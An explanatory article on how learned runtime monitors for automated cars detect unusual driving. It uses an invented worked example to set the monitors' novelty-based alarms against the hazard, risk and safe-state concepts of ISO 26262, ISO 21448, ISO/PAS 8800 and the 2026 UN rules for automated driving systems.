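# Safety assurance for learned runtime monitors in automated driving

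## What a learned runtime monitor does and what its alarms mean

An automated car's software perceives the road, plans a path, and controls steering and speed. A runtime monitor is a separate component that observes this software while the car is driving and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback, such as slowing down, pulling over or stopping. Some monitors check fixed rules. A learned runtime monitor instead contains a model trained on ordinary driving, called the learned nominal model, and raises an alarm when events on the road differ too much from that model's predictions.

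Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Learned monitors do not fit neatly into safety assurance because their alarms mean that a situation is unusual, while road-vehicle safety standards deal with hazards, which are potential sources of harm.

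### The driving function and its monitor

The driving function is the software, wholly or partly learned, that perceives the road and drives the car. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls this software's job the dynamic driving task. The term covers the real-time operational and tactical work of driving in traffic but excludes strategic choices (ANSI, 2018). BSI (2023) defines automated driving as the system's performance of that whole task within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of specified conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, for which engineers designed it.

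More and more of this software is learned. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes an industry moving from chains of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control towards single models that turn camera images directly into a path. The paper studies one such model, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, which has ten billion parameters. It produces a written reason for each manoeuvre and a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

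Conventional safety engineering starts from a complete specification of what a component must do, but nobody can write one for learned perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pedestrians. An engineer can require that the car detect them, but cannot specify, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and light. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds that this gap is mostly why engineers use machine learning, since a model can learn from examples instead.

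Testing does not close the gap either. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving could take more than 6.62 billion kilometres. Monitoring therefore carries on where testing stops, and Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, call it an extension of testing into operation. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, are careful to say that it complements offline testing and cannot replace it. The monitors in their survey run alongside the network and leave it unmodified. Some read the network's inputs, others its internal layers or its outputs, and each choice has a weakness:

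- monitors of inputs catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtle ones;
- monitors of internal layers often need a lot of computing power;
- monitors of outputs suffer from the tendency of neural networks to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

*EvoEye* (2026) names two measures used by older, rule-based monitors: time-to-collision, the seconds left before two road users meet if both carry on as they are, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal limits on safe motion. Both roughly measure danger, whereas a learned nominal model measures similarity to past driving. This difference affects every step of the monitor's work.

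### From observation to fallback

In this invented example, a car drives along a two-way town street at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). Its monitor uses a nominal model to predict the car's lateral position (its place across the width of the road) with a standard deviation of 0.15 m. The alarm threshold is three standard deviations, or 0.45 m.

The monitor first reads its input, which in the example is the lateral position, sampled ten times a second. Real monitors read camera images, the recorded movements of other road users, or the internal values of the driving function.

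Next, the monitor compares the reading with the nominal model. If the model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, a poor reconstruction is a sign of novelty, because the network does well on the kind of image it was trained on and badly on others. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) describes a different method, which condenses the behaviour of objects in the training data into numerical summaries, treats these as normal, and fits a detector to them.

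The comparison yields a score, which for the invented car is the distance between actual and predicted position divided by the standard deviation: *s* = |*y* − *ŷ*| / 0.15 m. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) fit a probability distribution to the internal features that a driving model produces on its training data, and score a new frame by how improbable its features are under that distribution. They state that this score measures novelty and is not a probability of failure. For comparison, they train a second kind of monitor on labelled examples of the driving model's errors.

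A threshold then turns the score into a yes or no, and engineers set it in different ways. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) sets it at a chosen quantile of the scores of past ordinary observations, so that, for example, 95 per cent of them fall at or below it. This controls how often ordinary driving sets off the alarm, but it doesn't take danger into account. Advani and colleagues choose the threshold that best separates frames with large errors from the rest. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates it on data with known ground truth so that a perception fault will very probably trigger the alarm. The last two methods need recorded failures, which a model of ordinary driving does not supply.

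The three-sigma rule of the example belongs with the quantiles. If departures from the prediction follow a normal distribution, about 0.27 per cent of ordinary readings exceed three standard deviations. At ten independent readings a second that makes one alarm roughly every 37 seconds. (Successive positions of a real car are far from independent, so the alarms would come in clusters.)

When the score crosses the threshold, the monitor has found a deviation and raises an alarm. Deciding whether the deviation is safe or unsafe is a separate step, called the verdict. Sinha and colleagues separate the two steps in a system they tested on small drones and simulated cars, because "not all anomalies lead to system-level failures". A fast detector runs twenty times a second, comparing each observation with stored ones. A slower large language model runs only if the detector flags an anomaly. It judges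 whether the anomaly is a hazard, and the system then either continues as normal or carries out one of several prepared interventions.

The last step is the fallback, and there is little time for it. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during the two seconds a verdict might take. Sinha and colleagues therefore have the controller keep several escape paths open, along with the option of driving on, for as long as the language model may need. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that detection is ineffective if the response comes too late for a safe intervention. It asks designers to specify, for each monitored condition, the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. The invented monitor has a signal and a threshold but no such authority, so nothing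 in it gives a verdict.

Some real systems trigger a fallback as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. Aslam and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a monitor that detects anomalies in camera images, and had a person lie down in its path in a car park. The training data contained no pedestrians in that posture, so the monitor flagged the scene and the car made an emergency stop. After the team retrained the perception model on the recorded scene, the model recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer flagged the scene or triggered a stop. This is the intended behaviour, because the driving function is responsible for avoiding pedestrians the car has recognised. The person was lying in the car's path both times, and the monitor responded differently only because the scene was no longer new to the model.

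### Four cases

Four things may happen to the invented car.

- **Case A.** It moves 0.9 m aside for an opening car door, with the space beside it clear.
- **Case B.** It drifts 0.3 m towards a cyclist riding alongside.
- **Case C.** It misreads the lane markings and moves 0.9 m towards an oncoming car.
- **Case D.** It drives as usual, within a few centimetres of the predicted position.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
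|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (more than 0.45 m) | Case A: false alarm | Case C: correct alarm |
| **Not flagged** (0.45 m or less) | Case D: correctly quiet | Case B: miss |

Cases A and C have the same score, six standard deviations, so no threshold on this score can separate them. Case B scores two standard deviations. To catch it, the engineers would have to lower the threshold to just under 0.30 m. About one ordinary reading in 22 would then also set off the alarm, and case A would still be flagged. The monitor does not measure what separates safe from unsafe here (a door, a cyclist, an oncoming car).

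A second stage that checks the surroundings after an alarm could dismiss case A and confirm case C, but it would miss case B, which raises no alarm.

Yu and colleagues report the same four counts for a real detector. They had people label 100 paths that Alpamayo 1.5 had planned in simulation, 9 of them unsafe and 91 safe, and ran SelfOracle, a monitor that scores camera images by reconstruction error. One version flagged 3 of the unsafe paths and 16 of the safe ones, so it missed 6 unsafe paths and correctly raised no alarm for 75 safe ones. Nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. The comparison also puts SelfOracle at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it detects unusual images while the labels concern the planned path. But the invented example describes the same mismatch, and anyone who uses such a monitor has to accept it.

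### Three boundaries a monitor may guard

"Unusual" itself has more than one meaning. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the boundary they guard, and distinguish three.

The ODD is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. An ODD monitor checks these conditions before the learned model processes the input, mostly with explicit rules and often with extra sensors. The training distribution is the range of data similar to what the model was trained on, and an input from outside that range is out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD monitor, in the strict sense that Dario and colleagues propose, checks only inputs and related data such as sensor readings. The model scope is the set of inputs for which the model gives the correct answer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines it as *D*<sub>f</sub> = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},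 where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) is the true one. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal states or outputs for signs of error once the model has begun to process the input.

An input can be inside one boundary and outside another. Suppose the invented car's ODD is dry town streets in daylight, and its training data contain no examples of opening car doors. Case A is then inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. It is also inside the model scope, because the driving function did the right thing. If the training data include lane markings like those in case C, then case C is inside the ODD and the training distribution but outside the model scope.

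Data can also match the training distribution but fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of training images for an aircraft landing system against the system's ODD and found that only 7,868 of 12,212 images, about 64 per cent, lay inside it. They discarded the rest. They note that the training distribution and the ODD are unrelated in theory, but they depict the distribution as a region within the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting data to match the ODD.

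The training distribution is also the hardest of the three to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened an image classifier's input pictures in steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the original pictures to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9 per cent, and no point on that scale marks where out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs begin. An ideal OOD monitor might reject every picture at the first step, even though the classifier got four fifths of them right. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard. The term "out-of-model-scope" needs care, because *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it when the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its prediction relies, whether or not the prediction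 is right.

A learned nominal model can belong to either class, depending on what it monitors. If it monitors camera images, it is an OOD monitor. If it monitors the driving function's outputs, as in the invented car, it counts as an out-of-model-scope monitor, although it was trained only to recognise what is ordinary. Model scope still concerns correctness rather than harm. A driving function that mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry is wrong, but the mistake usually has no consequences.

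None of the three boundaries coincides with the line between safe and unsafe, and researchers and engineers disagree about who or what should draw that line. Some would use hazard analysis, in which engineers work out beforehand what could cause harm and derive the monitor's limits from it, as Aslam and colleagues do for a second monitor in their car. Others treat departure from normal driving as a warning, arguing that nobody can list every danger in advance. A third group counts only errors with consequences on the road. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for example, presents a monitor that detects only safety-critical mistakes in predicting what other road users will do. A fourth group would leave the final decision to a checker simple enough for engineers to verify, which would reject an unsafe command and substitute a fallback.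 The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does much the same when it predicts an unsafe outcome.

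## How road-vehicle standards define hazards, risk and safe states

All four views use terms from road-vehicle standards, especially *hazard*, *risk* and *safe state*. Most of the definitions come from three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. ISO 21448 covers harm that a system causes without malfunctioning, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to components that use artificial intelligence. A learned driving function can cause harm whether or not it malfunctions, so its developers need all three.

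### Hazard analysis in ISO 26262

The first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, applied to passenger cars, and the second, from 2018, applies to all road vehicles except mopeds. The standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, which excludes property damage. It restricts hazards to those caused by malfunctioning behaviour, in which the system fails or does something its designers did not intend. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard allows some risk to remain and requires only the absence of *unreasonable* risk, meaning risk that a society would judge unacceptable in the given context.

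Engineers turn these definitions into requirements through a hazard analysis and risk assessment. The example here is the invented car from the previous section, assumed to have no human driver.

The analysis starts with the item definition, which describes the system under study, its purpose, its limits and its connections to other systems. Here the item is the whole automated driving system, from cameras to steering, for use on dry town streets in daylight. The engineers rate the hazards as if the item had no internal safety mechanisms, including the runtime monitor. Otherwise a team could rate a hazard as mild because a monitor would catch it, and then build the monitor to the weak requirements for mild hazards.

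Next the engineers list malfunctioning behaviours. They often take each function and ask what happens if the car does it too much, too little, not at all, at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. For steering, the car might move sideways when it should go straight. The cause, such as a corrupted memory cell, doesn't matter at this stage.

A hazard can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another, so engineers combine each hazard with operating situations. They call each combination a hazardous event and give it three ratings.

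| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | no injuries | light to moderate | severe, survival probable | life-threatening or fatal | – |
| Exposure (E) | incredibly unlikely | very low probability | low, under 1% of operating time | medium, 1–10% | high, over 10% |
| Controllability (C) | controllable in general | at least 99% of people avoid the harm | 90–99% | under 90% | – |

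The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. The level below A is QM, for quality management, where ordinary quality processes are enough. ISO 26262 gives the results in a table, but adding the ratings produces the same results if none of them is zero. A sum (S + E + C) of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and anything lower gives QM.

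For the hazard "car moves sideways without reason", three of the many hazardous events could look like this:

| Operating situation | S | E | C | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way street at 50 km/h, oncoming traffic | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Same street, cyclist riding alongside | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Car park at walking pace, people nearby | S1 | E2 | C3 | 6 | QM |

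A head-on collision at a closing speed of 100 km/h can kill, so severity is S3. The car meets oncoming traffic for more than a tenth of its operating time, so exposure is E4. Nobody in the car can steer it back, and an oncoming driver has little time to swerve, so controllability is C3.

The engineers derive safety goals, the top-level requirements, from the hazardous events. One goal can cover all three rows: the car must not move sideways into the path of other road users unless the manoeuvre calls for it. A goal that covers several events takes the highest level among them, here ASIL D. The engineers then break the goal down into requirements for individual components, which inherit its level.

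The absence of a driver changes the controllability rating. If the same fault occurred on the same street in a car with a lane-keeping assistant whose motor nearly any driver could overpower, the engineers could assign C1. S3, E4 and C1 add up to 8, or ASIL B. Without a driver, the event rises two levels, to ASIL D. C3 is not automatic for a driverless car, because the definition of controllability also includes the reactions of passengers and people outside the car. For example, a pedestrian can step back from a car that creeps forward. At 50 km/h, however, engineers can seldom justify a rating below C3, and the level then depends only on severity and exposure. For possibly fatal events, it is A, B, C or D as exposure goes from E1 to E4.

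The ratings involve judgement, and the percentages in the table come from a non-binding annex, so two manufacturers can rate the same event differently. SAE International, the engineers' association that published J3016, also published a guide, J2980, to reduce these differences.

A higher ASIL requires stricter methods of design, review and testing. ASIL D also has a target that random hardware failures cause fewer than one violation of the safety goal per 100 million hours of operation. This target does not limit how often a learned model gives wrong answers on hardware that is working correctly.

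ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a requirement between redundant components, a process called decomposition. Two sufficiently independent components built to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement. A QM component paired with one that carries all of ASIL D can also meet it, and this arrangement appeals to people who want a simple checker beside a learned driving function. Independence is difficult to achieve because a monitor that reads the driving function's internal features, or relies on the same camera, can fail for the same reason as the driving function.

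### Safe states and the time to reach them

ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode of the item, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. The 2018 edition added the words "in case of a failure", so the term does not cover normal driving, even though normal driving may well be safe. When the invented car moves aside for an opening door (case A), its monitor raises an alarm but nothing has failed, so the definition gives no safe state for the car to enter.

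For many driver-assistance functions, the safe state is "off". A lane-keeping assistant, for example, shuts down and warns the driver, who takes over the steering. But switching off the steering in a driverless car at 50 km/h would leave nobody in control. For such systems, ISO 26262 includes emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps the car acceptably safe until it reaches a safe state. For example, if one of a car's two steering channels fails, the car could use the other to pull over. Engineers must limit how long emergency operation may last, because the remaining channel can also fail.

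The standard measures the time available from the moment of the fault. The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism steps in. Against it stand the fault detection time and the fault reaction time, the latter ending when the car reaches a safe state or emergency operation. The rule is

detection time + reaction time < FTTI.

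Suppose that a steering fault makes the invented car drift sideways at a steady 0.6 m/s, and that a collision becomes possible once it has moved 0.9 m. The FTTI is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 seconds. The monitor's threshold is 0.45 m, which the car passes after 0.75 seconds. The monitor takes ten readings a second, so the alarm may come up to 0.1 seconds later, at 0.85. If a back-up steering channel needs 0.4 seconds to take over and stop the drift, the total is 1.25 seconds and the design meets the rule. Small changes can break it:

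| Drift | Threshold | FTTI | Detection | Verdict | Reaction | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.50 s | 0.85 s | none | 0.40 s | 1.25 s | in time |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.75 s | 0.475 s | none | 0.40 s | 0.875 s | too late |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.75 s | 0.35 s | none | 0.40 s | 0.75 s | no margin |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.50 s | 0.85 s | 2.00 s | 0.40 s | 3.25 s | too late |

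Lowering the threshold to 0.30 m adds an eighth of a second in the faster drift, which is still not quite enough, and causes more false alarms. A second stage that needs two seconds to produce a result takes longer than the whole interval, even in the slower drift. Such a design therefore needs an interim response that is acceptable whatever the result.

The timing rule is also difficult to apply to learned components because it measures time from a fault. If the driving function misreads the lane markings while the hardware is intact and the software runs as written, there is no fault to measure from. Engineers can measure from the first wrong output instead, but that takes the rule outside the standard that defines it.

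### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These can be insufficiencies of specification or of performance. In the first kind, the engineers did not specify the right behaviour, for instance what the car should do where temporary yellow markings cross the permanent white ones. In the second, the system is not capable enough to meet a correct specification. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the driver-assistance system seems to be working well.

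An insufficiency can stay hidden and harmless until a triggering condition occurs. In case C, the misread lane markings, the insufficiency might be that the car's perception model cannot always tell wet tar seams from paint, and the triggering condition might be a low sun that makes the seams shine. When that happens, every car that runs the same software is likely to make the same mistake at the same spot, whereas random hardware faults affect one car at a time.

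The hazard and the possible injury are the same as in the ISO 26262 example, but ISO 21448 assigns no ASIL. It calls for the manufacturer to set an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the criterion is met. If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate, a manufacturer must drive about 3*N* kilometres without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in *N* kilometres, because e<sup>−3</sup> is roughly 0.05. For a rate of one in 10 million kilometres, that means about 30 million kilometres without an event. Similar calculations for fatal accidents lead to the billions of kilometres that Aslam and colleagues cite.

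ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous for the system in question. The examples again use the invented car.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a parked car's door opens and the car moves aside | Area 2: low sun on wet tar seams, after tests have revealed the error |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a carnival float that nobody thought of and the car handles well | Area 3: a van with a road painted on its rear doors, which nobody thought of and the car tries to follow |

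Development should shrink the two hazardous areas. For a scenario in area 2, engineers can improve the function or restrict its use, for example by excluding low sun from the operational design domain, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They first have to explore area 3, using long test drives, randomised simulation and analysis of what might confuse the sensors. Each hazardous scenario they discover moves from area 3 to area 2. Searching cannot prove that area 3 is empty, so the standard requires manufacturers to argue that what remains there is small enough and to keep looking for new hazards after the car is on sale.

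A learned monitor may or may not raise an alarm in any of the four areas, although it seems suited to area 3 because it needs no list of dangers. The Volkswagen ID.3's stop for a person lying in its path illustrates that appeal. But a scenario is "unknown" in ISO 21448 if the developers don't know about it, whereas the monitor flags what is unusual relative to the data behind its model. Every engineer's list of scenarios includes opening doors, yet the monitor flags case A if the nominal model's data included none. Drifting towards a cyclist is a known hazardous scenario, yet the monitor raises no alarm in case B.

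### ISO/PAS 8800 and the current editions

ISO 26262 relies on complete specifications, which learned perception lacks. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 to address learned components. It keeps the vehicle-level hazards and safety goals that engineers derive from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and describes how to apply them to an AI element.

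Most of the document's additions concern the stages where a learned component gets its behaviour. It gives data sets their own life cycle of requirements, design, checks and maintenance, much like that of software. If the safety goal is to avoid pedestrians, developers have to state which postures, clothing and light conditions the training and test data must contain, then verify that the data contain them. The document also gives guidance on analysing why a model's outputs fall short, on testing, and on building an assurance argument, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim that the element is safe enough.

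ISO/PAS 8800 covers monitoring during both design and operation. During design, monitoring is one of the architectural measures that can contain a model's errors, along with redundancy and plausibility checks on outputs. During operation, it is part of the manufacturer's continuing duty to collect field data, look for changes in the world or in the model's performance, and re-examine the assurance argument when the evidence changes. For example, a new type of electric scooter could invalidate a test set that was adequate the year before. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a detection rate or a threshold for an on-board monitor, so the developer has to derive and justify both.

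A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement. It is valid for three years and can be extended once for three more, after which ISO must convert or withdraw it. The ISO 26262 working group has also been preparing a third edition of that standard, but manufacturers are working with the older texts for now. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, August 2026) still names the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as the standards that demonstrate compliance with the current state of technology.

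### The minimal risk condition

ISO 26262 ties the safe state to a failure of the item. An automated car may also have to abandon a trip because of sudden fog, a flooded road or a passenger who grabs the wheel. SAE J3016 uses a broader term, the minimal risk condition, for the state the car should then reach. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes the J3016 definition as a condition to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle, after the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The 2021 edition of J3016 narrowed the definition to a stable, stopped condition.

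The wording changed similarly in Britain. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records a January 2020 version, in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", and a June version, in which the vehicle comes to a "stable, stopped condition" to reduce the risk of a crash. The June version defines the condition by the stop and its purpose rather than by the resulting risk, so a car can satisfy it while the risk remains considerable.

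"Minimal" is also ambiguous about what the risk is compared with, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates two meanings. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best the car can achieve given all its present constraints, including those of the automated driving system. The *expected* one takes into account the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings but assumes no limitation in the automated driving system. If a car with sound brakes and steering is beside an empty hard shoulder but its software has lost track of the lanes, stopping where it is may be the attainable condition, while the expected one is stopping on the shoulder. The attainable sense therefore sets an easier target for a less capable system. According to the Stanford page, J3016's definition matches the attainable sense, but people often use the term in the expected sense, as J3016 itself sometimes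 does.

ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies the minimal risk manoeuvres that lead to this condition. It sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A draft second part covers stopping on the shoulder. The choice of manoeuvre depends on the situation and on which vehicle functions still work. For example, a car that has lost its lane detection cannot reliably follow a bend while it brakes.

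ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction with the system before a car in a minimal risk condition resumes operation. The European Union's type-approval rules let a fully automated vehicle leave this condition only after self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that its cause is gone. A false alarm that ends in a stop can therefore delay the car by more than a few seconds. Kröger and Brettin also point out that a minimal risk condition has the least risk in the circumstances but is not necessarily a safe state. ISO 26262 sets an absolute limit of no unreasonable risk, which even the least risky option may exceed.

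### The United Nations rules of June 2026

The global rules approved on 24 June 2026 consist of two texts with much the same technical content. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose parties can approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains that each party to the 1998 agreement has to take the text through its own national procedure.

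The UN Regulation is to be No. 185. According to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a page in an online register of vehicle rules, the drafters replaced a placeholder with that number in the final version. Papers for an October workshop, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), use the number without qualification. In the United Nations' (2026) formal notice to governments of 30 July, it is still in square brackets as part of a draft.

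The notice also settles the conflicting dates for entry into force. Under its terms, the UN Regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. UN News had expected the rules to take effect roughly a month after the June vote.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026. A safety management system is the way a manufacturer organises itself to handle risk throughout the product's life, and auditors have to inspect it.

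The safety case is the assurance case used in engineering practice. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, calls it the "center of gravity" and describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For the invented car, a top claim might be that the risk of leaving the lane is acceptable. One supporting claim would be that the monitor detects dangerous drift in time, with the timing calculation and measured miss rates as evidence. If the evidence shows only that the monitor recognises unusual positions, however reliably, the supporting claim fails.

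Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft requires the whole automated driving system to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. That level of driving has no numerical value. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the human driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers are to explain how they determine and apply the level, and no single approach has priority. One company might compare crash rates with those of attentive drivers, while another might model how quickly such a driver brakes. Both approaches compare the system with good driving, whereas a learned nominal model compares it with usual driving. A competent driver moves aside for an opening door, so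 case A would count in the car's favour.

There is some uncertainty about whom the car has to protect. In May 2026 the experts considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of other road users. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question to a later meeting. The draft already listed animal behaviours among the things a car must deal with. ISO 26262, by contrast, covers only harm to people.

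When the car cannot go on, the UN texts require a *mitigated* risk condition, which has the same initials as SAE's *minimal* risk condition. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems with a fallback user, who must take over on request, from systems without one. If that person is absent or does not respond, the car must bring itself to the mitigated risk condition, which the post describes as "a safe and controlled state". The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs is more modest. Under it, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights, and may stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. The guidance also notes that the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops.

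This guidance is not final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption, which is after the UN Regulation is due to take effect.

Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report on their performance, and each car must carry a data recorder for automated driving. This monitoring tracks a fleet over months for the authorities, while a runtime monitor acts on a single car within seconds. Manufacturers must report, among other occurrences, any failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the situation called for it. In an April 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, SAE noted that this item does not require a report when the car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define.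 On that reading, the item would not cover a car that stops just beyond a blind bend.

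## The view that hazard analysis should decide what is unsafe

Moving 0.9 m sideways is unsafe when there is an oncoming car to hit, but not in itself. Engineers who have done a hazard analysis have already written down that combination, rated it and set a safety goal that forbids it. On this view, a monitor's verdict that something is unsafe has to trace back to such a goal, and an alarm that doesn't is evidence only that something is different.

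Whether an action is safe depends on road conditions as well as other traffic. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, give the example of a braking action that avoids a collision in one situation but comes too late on a snowy road, even though the braking itself is the same.

Tracing a verdict to a goal has practical uses too. The goal's ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must build the monitor, and the fault-tolerant time interval gives the deadline for the response. After a crash, an investigator can follow the reasoning from the alarm back to the harm the engineers wanted to prevent. An engineer can defend the learned monitor's 0.45 m threshold in the invented car only by saying that ordinary driving seldom exceeds it.

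Gautham and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 requires traceable evidence from requirements through design to implementation. They find that most monitoring frameworks concentrate on *how* to monitor and assume that an earlier safety analysis has settled *what* to monitor. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists among its key questions how to derive monitor requirements from safety objectives.

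### Two senses of deviation

Engineers who analyse hazards also use the word "deviation", but they mean a departure from what the car *should* do, whereas a learned nominal model detects departures from what *usually* happens. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) use six deviations in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*. Acceleration, deceleration and a change of course angle can each be missing when the situation requires it, or happen when they shouldn't. The table applies both senses of "deviation" to the four cases and adds a fifth event, in which the car fails to move aside for the opening door.

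| Event | Departs from intended behaviour | Departs from usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: moves 0.9 m aside for a door | no | yes |
| Case B: drifts 0.3 m towards a cyclist | yes, improper course change | no |
| Case C: moves 0.9 m towards an oncoming car | yes, improper course change | yes |
| Case D: drives as usual | no | no |
| Drives straight on towards the open door | yes, missing course change | no |

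In the last row, the car stays exactly where the nominal model predicts, so the monitor reports nothing until the car hits the door.

The two senses agree as long as the usual behaviour is also the right one, but training data do not guarantee that. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a US recall of a driving automation system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). A nominal model trained on recordings of those cars would have learned to treat rolling stops as normal, and might have flagged a car that stopped properly.

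Under the first sense, somebody has to write down the intended behaviour. This is much more work than taking the standard from recordings, as a nominal model does.

### From deviating behaviour to hazardous scenarios

Graubohm and colleagues turned to deviations because the conventional procedure had become unmanageable. An earlier project on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder identified 37 possible malfunctions and 108 relevant scenes. Combining them systematically produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Automatic filtering left 750 for people to assess by hand.

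Many of these scenarios were duplicates, because different malfunctions can move a car in the same way. Poor lane detection, wrong localisation, a planning error and a defective steering actuator can all send it into the opposite lane. The conventional procedure combines every malfunction with every scene. Graubohm and colleagues instead combine each scene with outwardly visible deviations. All 37 malfunctions fit into their six deviations, so the same scenes produce about a sixth as many combinations.

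Hazard analysis suits a learned driving function because it can be done without knowing which part of a network went wrong. It also covers deviations that no single malfunction explains.

The team applied it in UNICARagil, a German research project on four driverless cars for city traffic. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, walks to the centre line and waits. The car should slow down, move to the far side of its own lane and pass at low speed. Experts went through the possible deviations from this behaviour and looked for a source of harm, someone exposed to it and a mechanism connecting the two. They found three scenarios that were hazardous to the pedestrian, in which the car doesn't slow down, speeds up or turns towards the person. Two more were hazardous to the passengers, because the car brakes suddenly or turns into something at the roadside. The experts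 also considered a car that fails to move over within its lane, but they did not list this as a hazard. So even a departure from intended behaviour needs a further judgement before it counts as unsafe.

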